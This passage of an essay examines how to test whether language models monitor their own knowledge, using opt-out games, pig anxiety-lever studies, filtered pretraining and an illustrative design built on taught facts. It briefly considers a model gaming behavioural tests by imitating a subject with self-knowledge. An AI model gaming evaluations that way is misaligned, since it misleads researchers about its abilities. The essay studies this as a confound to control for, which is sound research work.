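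Andrews and Birch recommend looking past an AI system's behaviour to deep features of its design that it can't game. They think researchers will discover which features matter for sentience only by studying many animals in which it evolved separately. That could take decades. Researchers can test monitoring without waiting for that work, because they can check the results against the model's errors.

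### What a one-letter answer leaves in place

In many opt-out tests the model replies with one letter, so it can't write out its doubts and then respond to them. But the question still passes through every layer of the model before the letter appears, and those layers can compute something equivalent to "people rarely know this". The choice of letter may therefore still depend on language the model has learned.

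The instructions that let the model pass or hand the question over are also in words, and any mention of being unsure connects the game to what the model has read about unsure people.

Birch co-authored a study of language models that has this weakness in a more serious form. Scientific American's *Could Pain Help Test AI for Sentience?* reports that the idea came from an experiment in which a team gave hermit crabs electric shocks of varying voltage and noted when they abandoned their shells. The language models had to weigh points in a game against pain. The crabs received real shocks, but the models only read about a penalty, so their choices may reflect what people write about pain. Opt-out tests have less of this problem because researchers don't have to describe uncertainty to a model. They can ask a question it can't answer, which puts it in whatever state it has when it lacks an answer.

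Training text also describes tests like these. It includes advice about when to guess in exams, quiz shows in which contestants pass, and presumably many articles about Smith's dolphin and Hampton's monkeys. Andrews and Birch noted that their essay would soon enter the training data of some models. A model could therefore have learned that a subject with self-knowledge declines the hard trials, and could imitate such a subject.

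### Following people's errors or its own

To imitate self-monitoring convincingly, a model has to decline the trials that are hard for that model. Its training text is a good guide to what people find hard, but a model's errors don't always match people's. Researchers can use the mismatches to separate imitation from monitoring, even in a model that has learned introspective vocabulary.

Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. Most people know the answers to 50 of the questions, and few people know the rest. A model that imitates people declines the 50 questions that few people could answer. A model that monitors its own knowledge declines 80% of the questions it would miss and 20% of those it would get right.

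| Questions | Number | Imitating model declines | Monitoring model declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people know, model right | 40 | 0 | 8 |
| Most people know, model wrong | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Few people know, model right | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Few people know, model wrong | 30 | 30 | 24 |

Overall, the imitating model declines 75% of the questions it would miss and 33% of those it would get right, a 42-point gap that looks like self-knowledge. But it declines every question that few people could answer and none that most people could answer, so its gap within each group is zero. The monitoring model has a 60-point gap in both groups.

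A model could also learn which tasks to decline by reading about other language models, since training text discusses what they tend to get wrong, such as counting the letters in a word. Researchers therefore need to compare the model's choices with other models' errors as well as people's.

The measure of what people know will also be rough. Some questions in the "few people know" group will be much more obscure than others, and an imitating model that responds to this difference will show a gap even within the group. Ackerman controlled for several signs of difficulty, but a weak correlation that remains after such controls could still come from an unmeasured sign. The evidence is stronger if researchers control which answers the model knows, as Park's group did by teaching it invented facts.

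### How pigs reported anxiety with a lever

Another way to weaken the influence of learned language is to use a response that means nothing until the experiment gives it a meaning. *Evaluation of animal welfare by the self-expression of an anxiety state* (Carey and Fry, 1995), cited by Browning and Veit, did this with four young pigs and two levers. A pig got food after every 20 presses. When injected with salt water, it had to switch levers after each reward. When injected with pentylenetetrazole, a drug that causes anxiety in people, it got food from only one lever, which was the right-hand one for three pigs and the left-hand one for the fourth.

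The researchers then exposed the pigs to things that might upset a farm animal, without giving them the drug. Both levers gave food in these tests, so a pig couldn't learn from the food which lever was correct. A pig that wasn't anxious should have kept alternating.

| Test | Pigs that favoured the drug lever |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar wooden floor | 3 of 4 |
| Rubber ball in the food bowl | 2 of 3 |
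| Box cooled to 5°C | 2 of 4 |
| Meeting two strange pigs | 2 of 4 |
| Smell of a pig carcass | 2 of 4 |
| Ride in a trailer | 1 of 3 |
| Smell of thymol | 0 of 4 |

Changes in lighting had no significant effect either, so the pigs weren't simply reacting to any change.

An earlier paper, *A behavioural and pharmacological evaluation of the discriminative stimulus induced by pentylenetetrazole* (Fry and Carey, 1993), tested whether the pigs recognised some other effect of the drug, which causes convulsions at higher doses. Fry and Carey paired a tone with a mild electric shock. When the pigs later heard the tone alone, they responded as if they had received the drug. Diazepam, which relieves anxiety, blocked the response to both the tone and the drug. An anticonvulsant did not block the response to the drug.

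This is modest evidence, because there were so few pigs and only about half of them reacted to a typical test. Carey and Fry suggest that pigs differ in what makes them anxious. The lever might also stand for something broader than anxiety, such as feeling that something is wrong. Browning and Veit count the lever press as a direct self-report without symbols, although Carruthers's objection to the monkey studies applies here too. Even so, the pigs can't have learned what the lever meant from anyone's talk about anxiety.

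Researchers could try something similar with a language model by changing its activations instead of injecting a drug. They would lower its confidence on some trials, as Kumaran's group did, and reward an otherwise meaningless token only on those trials. The prompts would be the same with or without the change. They would then leave the activations alone and ask questions of varying difficulty. If the token appeared mostly on questions that the model would miss, it would be tracking something that the artificial and natural states share. However, the model might only have learned to detect that something unusual had happened to it, the problem that Singh's group raised. To check, the researchers could make equally large changes unrelated to confidence. These should not produce the token if it tracks confidence, much as the anticonvulsant left the pigs' response unchanged.

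### Payoffs that the prompt doesn't explain

A simpler version needs no extra training. Researchers could show the model a record of past questions, responses and points and let it work out the rules, instead of explaining the payoffs. Ackerman's game already conveys the teammate's ability this way, though it gives the rest in words.

Suppose the record covers 20 rounds. In ten, the response is the letter K, which always earns one point. The other ten show the model's own answers from an earlier test, of which six are right and earn two points each, and four are wrong and earn nothing. K averages 1 point a round and answering averages 1.2. A model that follows only these averages should always answer, while one that can tell which questions it is likely to miss should use K for those.

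This removes words such as "unsure" from the prompt, but a model may still recognise the payoffs of a quiz with a pass option. The record also gives the model feedback. If all four wrong answers were about chemistry, the model could learn to use K for chemistry, so the researchers would have to balance the topics. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because a model might monitor itself well and still misuse K. The models that You's group tested often chose the action with the worse payoff even when the prompt stated the payoffs.

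Training by reward gives researchers more control. They would teach the model to use K on one task and then test it on another without feedback, much as in the transfer tests with monkeys. Park's group did something close to this, but its models said whether they knew an answer in words that already had a meaning. K has no prior meaning, so a model that post-training has made reluctant to admit ignorance would not bring that habit to K, and the researchers would know every reward it had received for using it.

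K may not stay meaningless, because a model rewarded for choosing K on questions it can't answer may link it to "I don't know". The test can still work. If the model's use of "I don't know" follows its own errors, its use of K will too. If it follows what people find hard, K will have the same problem, but comparing the model's choices with people's errors will reveal it.

### Training on text without talk of inner states

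A more drastic approach would keep the model from learning the vocabulary at all. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed this as a test of consciousness. As Nautilus' *This Test for Machine Consciousness Has an Audience Problem* explains, researchers would keep an AI from learning about human consciousness and ideas derived from it, such as ghosts, reincarnation and out-of-body experiences, then see whether it came up with such ideas anyway. Schneider argues that if the AI grasped them without having learned them, its understanding must come from its own experience. The article questions how many people are skeptical enough about machine consciousness to need this test but open enough to be persuaded by it.

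Šekrst (2026) reports in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, attributes a similar idea to Ilya Sutskever. Developers would train a model on text that never mentions consciousness. Šekrst argues that deleting such mentions from the training text would not be enough.

*Pretraining an LLM without mentions of consciousness*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the computing would cost between $3 million and $30 million. Filtering the text for a trillion-parameter model would cost about $1 million more. The proposal includes hiring someone to try to sneak mentions of consciousness past the filter. It calls for large models because, according to the research group Anima Labs, interesting introspective abilities appear only above about 70 billion parameters. Someone already working on such a project replied that they had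 trained filtered models of around 3 billion parameters, and that it was quite difficult to build filters that catch everything.

Other replies noted that fiction is full of characters who wonder, remember and deceive. A filter strict enough to remove all this would change the text substantially, while a looser one would leave much of the structure of mental talk in place. One commenter thought a model trained on thoroughly filtered text wouldn't understand the researchers' questions. Another cited smaller experiments on grammar in which models reconstructed patterns that filters had removed.

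A filter for a metacognition test would be even harder to build, because "I forgot", "are you sure?" and "let me check" occur in almost every kind of writing. But opt-out tests would avoid one of the problems with filtering. Researchers can't usefully ask a filtered model whether it is conscious if it doesn't know the word, but they could teach it to use the opt-out response K through reward alone.

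The most informative test would compare a model trained on ordinary text with one trained on filtered text. Researchers would measure how well each model's use of K followed its own errors, after controlling for what people find hard. If the two did equally well, the ordinary model wouldn't have needed talk about doubt to succeed. The LessWrong proposal suggests a useful control, a third model trained on text without some unrelated concept. If that model also did worse, the cause might be the loss of text in general.

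For models whose training text is public, Šekrst's method offers an easier check. Researchers could count how often the text describes each of several opt-out games. A model that succeeded only at the games described often would probably be imitating those descriptions.

### Networks that never learn a human language

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, avoid human writing altogether. They trained two small networks, or agents, to cooperate on a task. Each agent could observe only its own state but needed information about its partner's, so they had to communicate using seven symbols that had no meaning at the start. Neither agent had a component that represented the agent itself.

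The agents' messages came to describe the sender's state, as the task more or less required. The agents also learned to compare the message they had sent with an echo of it and to respond when the two didn't match. Neither the task nor the networks' design alone predicted this, although it depended on the echo the researchers had supplied. Wu and Xiao ran controls to find out which parts the agents had learned. In one, the echo came from a different episode, so it looked normal but had no connection to the current message. In another, both agents' symbols arrived in random order without labels, so position didn't show an agent which symbols were its own.

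The agents can't have copied this checking from human descriptions of it. But Wu and Xiao did not test uncertainty, and the agents had no way to decline. Researchers could add a safe option and garble some messages, but they would then face the same problem as animal psychologists. Because the agents learn from reward, they might pass without representing confidence, as the simulated animals that Smith's group built did on opt-out tests. Success would also be little evidence about a language model, whose training is entirely different.

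### A test with taught facts and unexplained tokens

The following design combines several of these ideas to test why a language model opts out of questions. The model might be imitating what people find hard, avoiding topics on which it has learned not to answer, or monitoring whether it knows the answer. The design is an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

1. Researchers write 400 questions about a fictional country, half about its sport and half about its geography. In each subject, half of the questions sound easy, such as the name of the capital, and half sound obscure, such as the height of a village.
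2. They toss a coin for each question. If it lands heads, they teach the model the answer. If it lands tails, they show the model the question equally often without the answer, so that the question becomes just as familiar.
3. They train the model by reward on real trivia. It must first choose J or K, which the prompt never explains. After J, it answers and earns two points if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. After K, it earns one point and the trial ends. The researchers deliberately choose sport questions that the model mostly misses and geography questions that it mostly gets right, so that they know which topic it may have learned to avoid.
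4. They give it the 400 fictional questions with the choice of J or K, but no feedback. In separate conversations, they make it answer all 400, to check that the teaching worked.

Suppose that each combination of subject, apparent difficulty and whether the model was taught the answer has 50 questions, and that when the model has to answer, it gets every taught question right and every untaught one wrong. Whichever feature the model uses to decide, it chooses K on 80% of the questions that the feature marks as risky and on 20% of the others.

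| Share of questions on which the model chooses K | Imitation | Topic avoidance | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds obscure / sounds easy | 80% / 20% | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
| Sport / geography | 50% / 50% | 80% / 20% | 50% / 50% |
| Untaught / taught | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 80% / 20% |
| Points earned | 400 | 400 | 520 |

A model that always answered, or always chose K, would also earn 400 points. Imitation and topic avoidance earn no more because the coin tosses make the cues they rely on useless. An outsider who reads only the questions can't beat 400 on average either. A monitoring model earns more because it has information the outsider lacks, and perfect monitoring would earn 600.

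Real models would probably mix the three strategies. For example, a model might choose K for 65% of obscure-sounding questions and 35% of easy-sounding ones, and also for 60% of untaught questions and 40% of taught ones. We could detect both effects with this design, and the effect of teaching would be evidence of monitoring even though the effect of how a question sounds is larger.

The training in step 3 might create the model's ability to monitor its memory rather than reveal an existing one. To check, researchers could train a second copy with the same tokens but rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. If only the first copy used K for untaught questions, the reward training would have taught it either to monitor its memory or to connect K with a signal it already had. Testing for that signal in the second copy's activations would help decide between these two explanations.

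Carruthers could still give a score of 520 the same first-order explanation he gave for Hampton's monkeys, that the subject uses its memory without representing itself as ignorant. But what the model learned from text about doubt would not explain its choices.
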